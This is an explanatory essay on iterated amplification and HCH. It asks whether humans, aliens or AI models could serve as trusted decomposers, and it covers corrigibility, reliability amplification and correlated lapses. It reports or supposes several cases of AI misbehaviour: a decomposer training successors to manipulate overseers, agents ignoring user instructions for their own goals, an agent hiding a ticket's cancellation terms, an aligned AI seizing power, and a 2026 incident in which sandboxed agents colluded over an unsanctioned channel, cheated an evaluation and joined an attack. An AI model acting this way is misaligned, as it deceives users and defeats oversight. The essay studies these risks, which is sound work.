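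*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, lists four reasons why people's answers go wrong. People have biases, lack specialist knowledge, and can't do enough thinking in the time available, and the right answer may also depend on a particular community. For example, in a game where one player entrusts money to another, one community may think it right to give back at least half, and another may not.

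Irving and Askell focus on debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner, though UK AISI considers their ideas relevant to other methods too. They suspect that debate would help a strong judge overcome her biases but make a weak judge more biased, so the method would fail with judges below some threshold of ability. They call this only an intuition. If it also holds for amplification, being human isn't enough to qualify someone as H.

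In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Hilton and Irving propose a version of debate meant to tolerate these errors. They assume that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob argues that it's false, and both can appeal to a human's answers. Bob may also replace the human's answers with his own on up to a fraction ε of the questions. If both play perfectly, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement still holds with that many errors, whichever questions they affect.

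The difficulty is that ε has to be a fraction of a particular set of questions. A person who is wrong about 1% of the questions she normally meets may be wrong about most of the strange questions that skilled debaters would lead her to. One commenter worried about the reverse problem, that Bob could throw out everything relevant to a narrow topic. If ε is 1% and questions about burial law make up 0.1% of the total, Bob can overrule the human on all of them, and Alice may lose even when she's right. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts could help, and that otherwise developers might raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. That would measure how much error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, rather than how much error people make.

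Systematic human error is a serious objection to treating a human as a trusted starting point, but it doesn't favour aliens, who would make their own mistakes, which nobody has studied. It is a weaker objection to the idea that humans define good answers. Irving and Askell define the right answer as the one a person would give without her biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, so the standard is still human even when every actual human falls short of it. They also warn that people may not have a perfectly rational self underneath their biases, in which case it's unclear what the corrected person would say.

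### How long the human has to stay

Even if all three claims are true, a human might be needed only at the start. In the standard design, the model H′ already imitates how the human splits questions. Chi Nguyen, who wrote a long explanation of Christiano's agenda in 2019, expected that an AI system would probably end up doing both amplification and distillation by itself, because developers who kept humans involved would lose to those who didn't. She thought developers might find a way even earlier to train it to break up tasks without human interaction.

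A reader of her explanation asked in what sense "we" could correct an AI system once another AI system was overseeing it. Another suggested that people could still interrupt and demand a change to the algorithm, and that the system would allow it. The human would then no longer break up questions but would keep the authority to intervene.

How safe it is to let an AI break up the problems depends on which errors go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that automating alignment research would produce more undetected, systematic errors than leaving it to humans, because many of the tasks are hard to supervise. Splitting those tasks into easier ones may not solve the problem, since no existing method is good at combining pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Fifty encouraging answers about a transit plan might all rest on the same faulty passenger survey,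 and an AI that treats them as fifty separate reasons will be far too confident. People could still interrupt the AI, but they would first have to notice that the survey was faulty.

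## The view that good intentions are not enough without ability

A decomposer can mean well, and be known to, but still be bad at breaking up problems. A kind and honest ten-year-old probably couldn't plan a city's transit system, however many copies of her worked on it. Some researchers therefore ask how capable a decomposer has to be, and a few doubt that any human is capable enough.

### What a starting agent can reach

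Christiano described the problem in 2016 and called it capability amplification. He defines a policy as a rule that determines how an agent responds to what it observes, so people and question-answering systems both have policies. Capability amplification means using a policy A, as many times as necessary, to build a better policy A⁺. In his example, A can't say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. But it can say how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). Anyone who asks A those three questions can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

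Christiano writes B ⪰ C if people would be at least as happy with policy B as with policy C in any situation likely to arise. C is then reachable from A if either

- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some policy B is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

The second condition allows a chain of rounds in which each policy can be worse than the amplified system before it. This is useful because distillation usually loses something.

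An obstruction divides all policies into a lower set and a higher set, such that nobody can amplify any policy in the lower set to be at least as good as any policy in the higher set. If some policies can't be reached from a starting point, there is always an obstruction, with the reachable policies in the lower set and the rest in the higher set.

Christiano gives an artificial example in which a person's brain contains a random function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn its value for a string is to read the string to the person at one bit per second. If a round of amplification lasts a day, or 86,400 seconds, nobody can find out the value for a string of 100,000 bits. More rounds won't help, because each also lasts a day. The person could answer if someone read out the whole string, but no combination of shorter conversations will produce the answer.

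The policies amplification can reach also depend on H. Each round builds on H and the result of the previous round, so the amplified system is always equivalent to a large arrangement of copies of H, much like HCH. If no arrangement of copies of H could do a task, amplification can't reach a policy that does it. So replacing the human with an alien could change what the finished system can do, as well as which subquestions it generates.

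In Christiano's hardest case, copies of an H who has one day and has never encountered calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps H could not come to understand the theory in a day, whatever anyone showed them. The copies would then have to write correct sentences about general relativity without any of them understanding it. Christiano has guessed elsewhere that copies of a person could get from no calculus to general relativity, but here he says only that this sounds like a hard problem.

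### The universality threshold

The hope is that an agent above a certain level of ability, the universality threshold, won't meet any important obstruction. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Christiano thinks chimpanzees are below this threshold and most humans past some level of intelligence are above it.

Zhu, who wrote the FAQ, tries to make this plausible with Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person with an IQ of 160 would need 100 years to do what the first person does in one, and that the same ratio holds for each further 20-point drop. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion.

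The arithmetic is right, but Zhu assumes most of what the argument needs to show. Each step supposes that extra time makes up for a lack of ability, and an obstruction is a case where no amount of time does. Some differences in intelligence may be differences in speed, which time can make up for, just as a slow computer can eventually finish any calculation that a fast one can. But others may be differences in what a person can understand at all, and Zhu's calculation works only if there are none of these between 120 and 180.

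One critic said he would be surprised if copies of a person of median mathematical ability, with an hour each, could prove the theorem. Another participant replied that developers could choose an excellent mathematician and train her for the job, since Christiano thinks that some people might be arbitrarily competent in this arrangement even if others aren't. The critic doubted that an absolute threshold would happen to fall between ordinary people and unusually clever ones, who are so similar. But humans are the first species on Earth to develop science, so they are probably only just above whatever threshold science requires, and it wouldn't be surprising if some people were below it. The threshold may be much higher for agents with one day each, though, because the people who do science live for decades.

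Time matters because each copy has to learn what the earlier ones discovered. If a scientist exists for a week and needs two days to catch up, she has five days for new work. If catching up takes the whole week, neither she nor her successors can do any new work, so adding more scientists doesn't help. A critic who raised this problem thought half an hour per scientist would be much too short, but a week might be enough.

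Christiano replied that no single copy has to know everything. If a theory says that reality is the one thing that satisfies two conditions, one copy can be responsible for the first condition and another for the second. He claimed that this works for anything people can formalise. In his view, intuition only lets a person reach the same conclusions faster than the formal method would. This helps with theories somebody has already written down, but it's less clear how the copies would come up with a new one.

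If copies can look up what they lack, as Christiano hopes, whether an alien or an AI model is above the threshold doesn't depend much on what it knows at the start. An alien that has never heard of physics could be above it. But the agent has to understand new ideas from a copy's notes before its time runs out, and write notes that the next copy can use. It also has to notice mistakes. If each step in a chain of reasoning has a 99% chance of being right, 100 steps have only about a 37% chance of containing no errors. A model that knows a lot of physics could therefore be below the threshold because it doesn't catch its own errors.

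### People who act as transistors

Zhu describes a universal reasoner as one that can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Almost anyone who can follow simple rules with a pencil and unlimited paper meets this standard. It is therefore much too easy to meet, as an example with transistors shows. (A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a computer chip contains billions of them.)

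John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out that some versions of HCH could trivially do very impressive things. Someone could arrange the humans like a computer, with each human acting as a transistor, and give them a program for a highly capable AI. He called this "entirely useless for alignment".

Suppose each person in a huge crowd of kind volunteers watches two others and raises a hand unless both of them have raised theirs. Engineers can build any digital circuit out of this one rule, so with enough volunteers the crowd could run a program that plans bus routes or one that designs a poison. The volunteers would follow the same rule in both cases and couldn't tell which program they were running, so their kindness would make no difference. In this extreme case, any well-intentioned agent that followed the rule would do, including an alien, but so would a person who meant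 harm.

All of the ability and all of the danger come from the program, so anyone who already had a program they could trust wouldn't need the volunteers.

Christiano's own proposal, which breaks problems into tiny pieces, resembles this in some ways. *Universality and security amplification* points out that if an overseer who sees only such pieces is above the threshold, developers could record its answers in a giant lookup table and get arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by consulting the table enough times. The table would have no intentions, but unlike the rule about raising hands, it would contain a sensible person's answers to meaningful questions, such as when a certain event happened, and some of those answers might recommend checking with the user.

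The difference is how much of the deciding happens in pieces that the decomposer understands. The FAQ lists as an open problem whether people can safely break up every task they care about without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors".

*Towards formalizing universality*, a later post, discusses whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but people fundamentally can't understand it. The post introduces a stricter property called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. The volunteers would lack it, since they could run a program without being able to answer any questions about what it had worked out.

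### Wentworth's case against splitting problems

In 2022, Wentworth argued that people are bad at splitting up hard problems and that anyone who has worked at a company should know this. He was deliberately harsh and said he didn't endorse every word on reflection. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and thought it would fail for the same reasons as ordinary ones. He argued that coordination is scarce, and so are good ways for people with different knowledge to work together.

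One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. She knows what she wants but not much law, so she relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one. People have had this problem for centuries and could make a lot of money by solving it, but he doesn't think they have a good general solution.

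An engineer who agreed with him described designing hardware in teams. Ten people could make something better than any of them could alone, but only because they kept explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and a person who knew only about lasers wouldn't have thought of it. The engineer expected that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

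Wentworth accepts that some problems can be split, since assembly lines exist. He cares whether a group can split every subproblem it meets in a whole task, such as solving AI alignment, without missing something crucial. He thinks people's weakness at this would carry over to most AI systems of this kind, because their parts imitate people. He also saw Ought's experiments with human teams as confirming what he expected.

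He doesn't think good intentions would prevent the failure. He says most bureaucrats are decent people who are honestly trying to help. Suppose one copy far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives a gripping argument for it. The copy above finds the argument convincing and passes it on. In an enormous tree this would happen many times, and at each level the most gripping messages would be the most likely to survive. The message that reaches the top might be extremely persuasive but false, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

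Christiano had already listed a similar danger in *Universality and security amplification*, where he says that a group exerts selection pressure on the patterns of behaviour that spread through it. He thought developers could probably deal with this by making the whole group more reliable and harder to attack, but he found the problem complicated and confusing.

### Why copies might do better than employees

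Wei Dai thought that Wentworth was relying too much on existing organisations. He said that in economic theory, most of the waste in firms and markets comes from people wanting different things. The copies in HCH all want the same thing, and their labour is free. Dai asked why this wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of ordinary organisations. He was sceptical of HCH himself, but thought that Wentworth was too confident.

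Rohin Shah added that because developers use the same model for every position, they have to work out only once how copies can cooperate well, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Wentworth accepted this but said that if so much depended on it, it should be central to the proposals and people should be testing it. Shah also noted that if each agent asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Wentworth was unimpressed, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

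Wentworth had a good answer about shared goals. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about what they could do. They then switched to a system in which people did as they liked and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The residents trusted each other to be honest, but the price still saved a great deal of negotiation because each person could see from it how much a risk mattered to the others.

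Unlimited free labour would help with this kind of problem, since a copy could spend as long as necessary finding out what the others needed. It helps less when nobody knows there is anything to find out. If the business owner doesn't realise that her lease affects the contract, and the lawyers don't know about the lease, a thousand more lawyers may not ask about it. Copies of one agent also tend to overlook the same things. Wentworth is probably right that shared goals aren't enough, but his evidence comes from people who each had to learn separately how to work together and had little time to do it, so it doesn't show that well-trained copies would fail.

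### Yudkowsky's challenge and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had raised a related objection with Christiano in 2018. He argued that if none of the parts understands what the system is doing, any understanding must come from how they interact, and the parts may not understand those interactions either.

Yudkowsky used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for handling symbols. Yudkowsky said that the whole room can understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. But the man can't use the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, good people inside a system they don't understand would have no way to make the system good.

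Yudkowsky's test case was agents who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stop existing. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives, without just operating a machine that does the thinking for them. He compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. Even if the agents were free to refuse a step, they couldn't tell whether the system was using the method for good or evil.

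Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he denied that misalignment appears whenever nobody understands the whole system. He thinks it comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that push hard towards some result other than the intended one. His plan is to start with weak agents that aren't doing any harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing such optimisation, and repeat.

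In the FAQ's example, someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents suggests increasing the number of views. Another group takes on this subgoal without knowing its purpose, and raises the number by counting every view three times. None of the agents meant any harm, but a decomposer also needs the skill to avoid steps like this one. It may not need to fully understand everything the system does.

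Yudkowsky said he didn't know what condition would guarantee that a system made of good parts would be good. Christiano's reply describes what the condition should achieve, but doesn't show that limited agents could meet it while inventing difficult mathematics. He accepted that if the agents did carry out harmful optimisation, amplification would be "back to square one". He thought the disagreement was really about whether people can break up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks.

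A lack of ability can also make a system less safe. Christiano has suggested that a group could replace a person's creative insight by searching through a huge number of possible ideas and evaluating each one. He warns that such a search is a powerful form of optimisation and might turn up an idea that fools whoever is evaluating it. A decomposer with fewer insights of its own has to rely on such searches more often.

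### A decomposer better than a human

Garrabrant guessed that well-intentioned aliens would do almost as well as people, but if ability matters this much, they might do better than people. An alien that could learn a whole science in an afternoon would spend less time catching up with earlier copies. It could work on larger pieces of a problem, and might see how the laser affects the algorithm without anyone explaining it. Wentworth's argument wouldn't count for much against such an alien, because his evidence is about people, and he extends it to AI systems on the grounds that they imitate people.

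A human decomposer might still be good enough. Shah is fairly optimistic that a person who could think for a very long time would reach what people now consider superhuman performance, though he notes that amplification has to achieve this in a particular structured way. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things, but he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent the wheel. If his doubt is justified, some well-meaning humans are unsuitable as decomposers, and cleverer people might reach the same limits on harder problems.

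Developers could also try to train an AI model to decompose questions better than any person. A model that only copies how a human splits questions will probably have many of the human's limitations. If developers instead reward the model when its splits lead to good answers, it might discover methods that no human would think of. But for a transit plan, they would first need to be able to tell which answers are good, and they were using a human decomposer partly because they couldn't.

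## What "well-intentioned" would have to mean

Garrabrant said that well-intentioned aliens could break up the problems, but he didn't say what they would intend. An alien could want the universe to go well, or want to help whoever asked the question, or want that person to stay in charge. These are all good intentions, but they lead to different behaviour.

- A benevolent agent wants the world to go well. It may decide that the fare would do more good as a donation to a malaria charity, and send the money there.
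- An intent-aligned agent is trying to do what the user wants, so it books the flight. If it knows that he tends to back out of family events and regret it, it may choose a ticket he can't cancel and not mention this.
- A corrigible agent also books the flight, but it tells him about the cancellation terms before it pays, because it is trying to keep him informed and in control.

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This describes the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it thought she liked apples. But it may be meaningless to ask whether a very limited agent is aligned with a user it can't recognise or communicate with. Donald Hobson's imagined aliens, who knew no English, might be in this position.

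Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) sets a stricter standard, because a corrigible AI must also leave its users in control. In an online discussion, he gave an example of an AI that is aligned but not corrigible. It has a definition of someone's long-term values and pursues them effectively, so it probably takes power from that person for a while to expand faster or keep them safer.

Iterated amplification seems to need a corrigible decomposer. In a comment on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), a critique by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, Wei Dai said that Christiano's scheme depends on the decomposer, H, trying to be corrigible, rather than trying to maximise H's own values or to maximise the user's values without keeping the user in control. Dai thought a religious fanatic would be unsuitable. Many kind people who think they know best would be unsuitable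 too.

### "Do you like bananas?"

Joe Collman's worry about motivation, from the 2021 conversation, shows how a benevolent decomposer could go wrong. He imagined a user asking "Do you like bananas?" of an HCH made of copies of someone who wants the best for the world. The person at the top might say yes, but the tree could also use its enormous computing power to work out advice that would save lives in the next five minutes. Collman thought that a person who cared about those lives would send back the advice instead of answering the question.

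Shah replied that developers shouldn't build the system out of such a person. They should choose someone who is trying to do what the user wants, and if the user dislikes what comes back, they have failed. Collman objected that HCH is a way of getting enlightened judgment, which may differ from what the user wants. Shah said that in that case HCH isn't trying to provide enlightened judgment. When Collman insisted that he would send the life-saving advice himself, Garrabrant laughed and said he wouldn't build an HCH out of Collman.

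Garrabrant also thought that people who care about the world might still follow instructions. Most copies in the tree would correctly believe that this was the best way to help, since a copy that gets a small chemistry problem and works on something else just adds noise. Hobson gave an example in which the question at the top is how to solve AI alignment. One branch may lead to designing better computers, and from there to the chemistry problem. Other copies are already working on everything else, so the copy that gets the chemistry problem helps most by solving it.

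That argument works for the chemistry question but not for the one about bananas, because no important project depends on the answer about bananas. Rob Miles, another participant, suggested that budgets might help. A copy that gets a simple problem and 10¹⁰⁰ units of resources might decide to do something cleverer with them, but a copy with a sensible budget could assume it was an ordinary part of a larger effort. Collman answered that a trivial question can also come with a sensible budget.

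He also doubted that a person would keep following instructions after enough reflection. He expected almost everyone to eventually become a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results. By his rough calculation, the expansion of the universe puts about two more stars out of reach every second. A system that took this seriously might find it hard to justify spending time helping someone with chemistry.

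Collman gave no evidence that reflection turns nearly everyone into a consequentialist, and many moral philosophers have reflected for decades without becoming one. But Garrabrant's argument about noise doesn't fully answer him, because it treats following instructions as a means to improving the world. *Corrigibility* warns that if an agent is corrigible only because that serves its long-term values, a slight difference between its values and the user's can turn the two into adversaries. Christiano prefers an agent that, when the user presses the off button, switches off because the user wants it to. Shah's answer is therefore better than Garrabrant's, as long as developers can find such an agent and it stays that way.

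Armstrong describes how a benevolent decomposer might even work against the people using the system. He imagines being H in an early round and trusting his own judgment, but not that of whoever will be H in later rounds, when the models are more powerful. So he asks his copies of the model for phrases that will persuade the later humans, and for advice on which tasks to delay. He can test the methods on himself. Distillation then trains the next model on all of this, and that model becomes very good at manipulating people. Armstrong points out that he wouldn't have to be evil or selfish to do this, and that it might seem moral.

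### A thousand chances to lapse

Even a corrigible decomposer might occasionally do something harmful. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. This would matter little if he worked alone, but a large tree contains many copies of him.

Suppose that each node in a tree has a 0.1% chance of a harmful lapse, that there are 1,000 nodes, and that the lapses are independent. The chance of at least one is

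1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that three independent agents replace each node and the majority decides. The node fails only if at least two of them lapse. With p = 0.001, the chance of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003,

and the chance of a failure anywhere in the tree falls to about 0.3%. The tree costs three times as much to run and is about 200 times less likely to fail.

Developers could repeat the trick by replacing each of the three agents with a group of three, and so on. Each repetition roughly squares the failure rate and multiplies it by three. With four layers, or 81 agents per node, even a tree of 10³⁰ nodes would have well under a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. So if lapses were independent, a fairly reliable decomposer would be good enough.

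Christiano calls the general problem reliability amplification. In the procedure he proposed in 2016, three agents talk and each suggests an action. They vote for every suggestion they approve of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Voting is harder here than in the calculation, because there may be many good answers. If one of the three agents is bad and the others can't tell which suggestion to trust, a random choice picks the bad one a third of the time. If each agent is bad with probability p, the chance that one of the three is bad is about 3p, so the group fails with probability about p and is no more reliable than a single agent. To do better, the good agents have to recognise good suggestions, or each other, more often than chance.

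They also have to be about as capable as the bad one. Christiano says that two friendly humans deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably fail, since it could influence the outcome far more than they could.

Reliability amplification also has to offset the lapses added in each training round, because a tree of agents is more likely to lapse than a single agent. Suppose a tree has ten nodes, each node is a vote among three agents, and the next model inherits the whole tree's failure rate. If the first agent lapses 1% of the time, the rate is about 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two. If the first agent lapses 5% of the time, the rate rises to about 7% and then 13%. The break-even starting rate is a little over 3%, above which the system gets less reliable with each round instead of more. These figures assume that good agents always win the vote when they are in the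 majority, so a real system would need a better starting agent.

### Why copies aren't independent

The calculations above assume that agents lapse independently. That might be roughly true of three strangers, but copies of one agent tend to lapse together, just as they make the same mistakes.

Voting helps much less if the copies share even a small fraction of their lapses. Suppose the lapse rate is still 0.1%, but a tenth of the lapses come from questions on which every copy lapses. Voting removes nearly all of the other lapses but none of these. In the tree of 1,000 nodes, the chance of at least one failure is then about 10%, instead of 0.3%. If all the lapses are shared, voting doesn't help and the chance stays at 63%.

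Distillation can teach a model the lapses that humans share. Garrabrant told Collman that training could tolerate humans who ignored their instructions a small part of the time, as it tolerates other noise in data. But if they reliably ignored instructions on one type of question, the model would learn to do the same. Collman feared that the model would learn a broader rule, such as that instructions don't apply when the stakes are high, and then treat every situation as high-stakes.

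Developers could use different agents at each node, perhaps a human, an alien and an AI model. Their weaknesses would probably overlap less, though someone would have to check. Researchers increasingly rely on several safety techniques at once because none guarantees safety, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) similarly asks whether those techniques fail independently or share failures.

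Christiano's response to shared lapses is security amplification, combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He counts any question that reliably makes an agent lapse as an attack, and he hopes to split questions until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack.

For this he needs a measure of how complicated a question is. He lets µ(Q) be the chance that a person inventing questions at random would come up with Q, and defines its complexity as

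k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A question that comes up often counts as simple here. Someone inventing questions will sometimes invent a bigger question first and then pick one of its subquestions. "When did it happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it comes up more often than either of those bigger questions. If each question has 16 subquestions, Christiano estimates that a subquestion will be simpler than the original if someone who saw only the subquestion would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original.

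If the simplest attack on one agent is more complicated than the simplest pieces, a group can break up any question that might contain such an attack and handle only safe pieces. An attacker then needs a more complicated attack to defeat the group. A group made of groups would be harder still to attack. Christiano says this measure of complexity can't be right, and he expects somebody to find a better one.

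He gives the example of an agent that fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". If each copy of the agent sees only one word of a message, no copy reads the phrase. But he accepts that the starting agent has to be reasonably secure, and that an agent that failed on a phrase as common as "one more" would probably be beyond help. He later added that his method of splitting up messages can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

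This condition is demanding for a non-human decomposer. People have some idea of what makes other people behave badly, such as threats, flattery and clever arguments, but nobody knows what would make an alien behave badly. Its equivalent of the solitaire phrase might be a word that appears in many everyday questions.

### How would anyone know?

Garrabrant's aliens are well-intentioned because he said so. Developers who wanted to use a real non-human decomposer would have to find out.

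Knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to establish that it is well-intentioned. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* notes that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans aren't trying to maximise it. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful may not be trying to help. Developers can read the reasoning it writes before answering, but this is evidence of its intentions only if that reasoning actually leads to the answer.

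Good behaviour isn't enough either, because it may depend on the situation. Armstrong's example is a spam filter that is aligned with people as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages, but might do harm if it gained that influence. He thinks even humans are aligned with themselves only conditionally, since in many circumstances someone can get a person to act against their own interests. Testers can check a decomposer on the tasks and powers it has today, but each round of amplification gives the next model harder tasks and more power.

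An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how large numbers of AI agents can behave when nobody intends them to work together. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Within four hours, they found a general way to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a repost of METR's summary by UNDEF, an Argentine university.

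If each of the 1,200 agents had a 0.1% chance of a harmful lapse, independent of the others, we would expect about one to join the attack. In fact, 700 of them, or 58%, joined, so a majority vote among all the agents might have approved it. Their lapses were clearly not independent, whether the cause was a shared tendency, their shared situation, or the messages they sent each other. This is strong evidence against assuming that a large group of AI agents will restrain its own members.

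The incident is much weaker evidence about decomposers. These agents were taking a test, not splitting up questions for a user, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents would lapse in iterated amplification. A well-designed tree would also control which messages its copies could exchange, though OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too. We also can't infer what the agents wanted from the number who joined. At least one refused to take part and called the activity malicious in its written reasoning.

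### Needing an aligned agent to build one

Using a well-intentioned AI to do the decomposing is circular, because iterated amplification is supposed to produce an AI that is trying to do what its users want, and this plan needs one before it can begin. Starting with a trusted human, or in principle a trusted alien, avoids this problem, but only humans are available.

Christiano proposes building up trust in steps. The first agent can be weak and need not understand its users perfectly, as long as it is corrigible. It then helps people build and check a slightly stronger one. *Corrigibility* explains why small errors shouldn't accumulate. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so it passes on any distortion in its version of the user's preferences. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the user's preferences, and even if it knows those only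 roughly, it knows that the user would want the next agent to understand them better.

Christiano describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an agent that starts out close enough to corrigible will tend to become more so over time. Dai found it plausible that corrigibility is easier to learn than values and tolerates more error, but warned that this might be "a mirage" that disappears on closer examination.

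Wanting a good successor doesn't guarantee building one, and Christiano himself says that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one by mistake. Armstrong objects to the step from one model, A(n), to the next, A(n+1). Developers might show that if A(n) is safe on its own tasks with its own powers, then A(n+1) is safe on those tasks with those powers. But they plan to give A(n+1) harder tasks and more options, and he thinks showing that it will be safe under those conditions is a completely different problem.

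*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that, in the original version of the idea, corrigibility gives engineers the chance to keep improving an agent's other properties, but doesn't attract the agent towards more corrigibility. On that view, a flaw in the agent's corrigibility won't necessarily get smaller, and it may stop people from fixing the rest. The essay treats Christiano's version as somewhat different, because there corrigibility comes from the agent caring about its user's approval of each action.

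Christiano thinks it is easy to predict that people don't want an AI to mislead them. Yudkowsky has suggested that this seems easy only from a human point of view, a doubt that matters especially for a non-human decomposer. Christiano disagrees, arguing that for any kind of mind, recognising a deceptive plan is much simpler than coming up with one. If Yudkowsky is right, an alien decomposer could sincerely want to keep its users in control and still not see that it was misleading them.

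Yudkowsky also worries that an AI that seems corrigible while it is weak might reconsider corrigibility when it becomes more intelligent, and start behaving in ways nobody foresaw. This is close to Collman's doubt about long reflection. Christiano replies that the AI would have learned corrigibility as part of how it reasons, not as a principle it could reconsider. He grants that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations, as anything a model learns can.

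The step-by-step answer works best when the first agent is too weak to do much harm and simple enough for people to check. A developer who starts with a modern language model has missed that stage. The model may know more physics than the people testing it, and they have to judge its intentions without the trusted, slightly weaker model that iterated amplification would have given them.

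## Whether physics problems break up more easily than social ones

Even a capable, corrigible decomposer needs a problem that comes apart. Garrabrant was confident that well-intentioned aliens could break up physics problems and much less sure about social ones, and most people would probably guess the same. But questions within physics vary a lot, and so do social questions. They can differ in at least three ways:

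- how strongly the parts of the problem affect each other
- how much unwritten knowledge of people it takes to choose the right subquestions
- whether anyone can check the answer

| Question | Do the parts interact strongly? | Does choosing subquestions take knowledge of people? | Can anyone check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far will the ball go? | Not much | Very little | Yes, with a tape measure |
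| Will it rain here three weeks from today? | Yes | No | Yes, by waiting |
| How many people will catch the number 9 bus on Monday? | A little | Some | Yes, by counting |
| Should the city replace its bus subsidy with cash payments? | Yes | A lot | Only in part |

Physics problems don't always break up more easily than social ones. Nobody can forecast rain three weeks ahead by giving each cloud to a different person, but a clerk with last year's ticket sales could make a good estimate of how many people will ride the bus on Monday.

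### Rooms and cubicles

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. His example is an insulated building with several rooms, each divided into cubicles. Heat moves quickly between cubicles in the same room and slowly between rooms.

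Suppose the temperature difference between two neighbouring cubicles halves every hour, and the difference between two rooms halves every ten hours. After five hours, about 3% of the difference between the cubicles remains, compared with about 71% of the difference between the rooms. Someone working out the temperatures in one room over the next hour can therefore ignore the other rooms. Over several days she can't ignore them, but she needs only the average temperature of each room, not a reading from every cubicle.

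This is close to what iterated amplification needs, because one copy can work on one room and pass a single number up the tree. Problems whose parts interact strongly can sometimes be divided too. The ball's speed determines the drag, and the drag changes its speed, throughout the flight. The decomposer could still cut the flight into fifths of a second, because each copy needed only a few numbers about the flight so far.

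Simon thought that social organisations were nearly decomposable too. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on his ideas, objects that labour unions and lobby groups influence politics without being neat subsystems of it. A business lobby might affect both a government's policies and a healthcare company's strategy. If one copy studies the government and another studies the company, it isn't clear which should look into the lobby. The objection shows that the parts of a society overlap, but not that the overlaps are always strong enough to matter.

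### A city's bus subsidy

Suppose 5,000 people in a city each take two bus trips a day. The buses cost $40,000 a day to run. Passengers pay half of this, at $2 a trip, and the city pays the rest. Someone proposes that the city give its $20,000 to the passengers instead, which comes to $4 a day each, and let the fare rise to cover the full cost.

One of Garrabrant's aliens might break up the question like this:

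- What fare would cover the cost? *$4 a trip.*
- How much more would each passenger pay? *$4 a day.*
- How much cash would each passenger get? *$4 a day.*
- Do people like choosing how to spend their own money? *Usually.*

The alien could reasonably conclude that nobody would lose and some people would gain.

But the first answer assumes that everyone keeps taking the bus. Suppose 1,500 people take the cash and buy bicycles, while the same buses keep running. The other 3,500 make 7,000 trips a day, so the fare has to be about $5.71. After subtracting the cash payment, each of them pays about $7.43 a day, up from $4. Some of them will probably leave too, and the fare will rise again.

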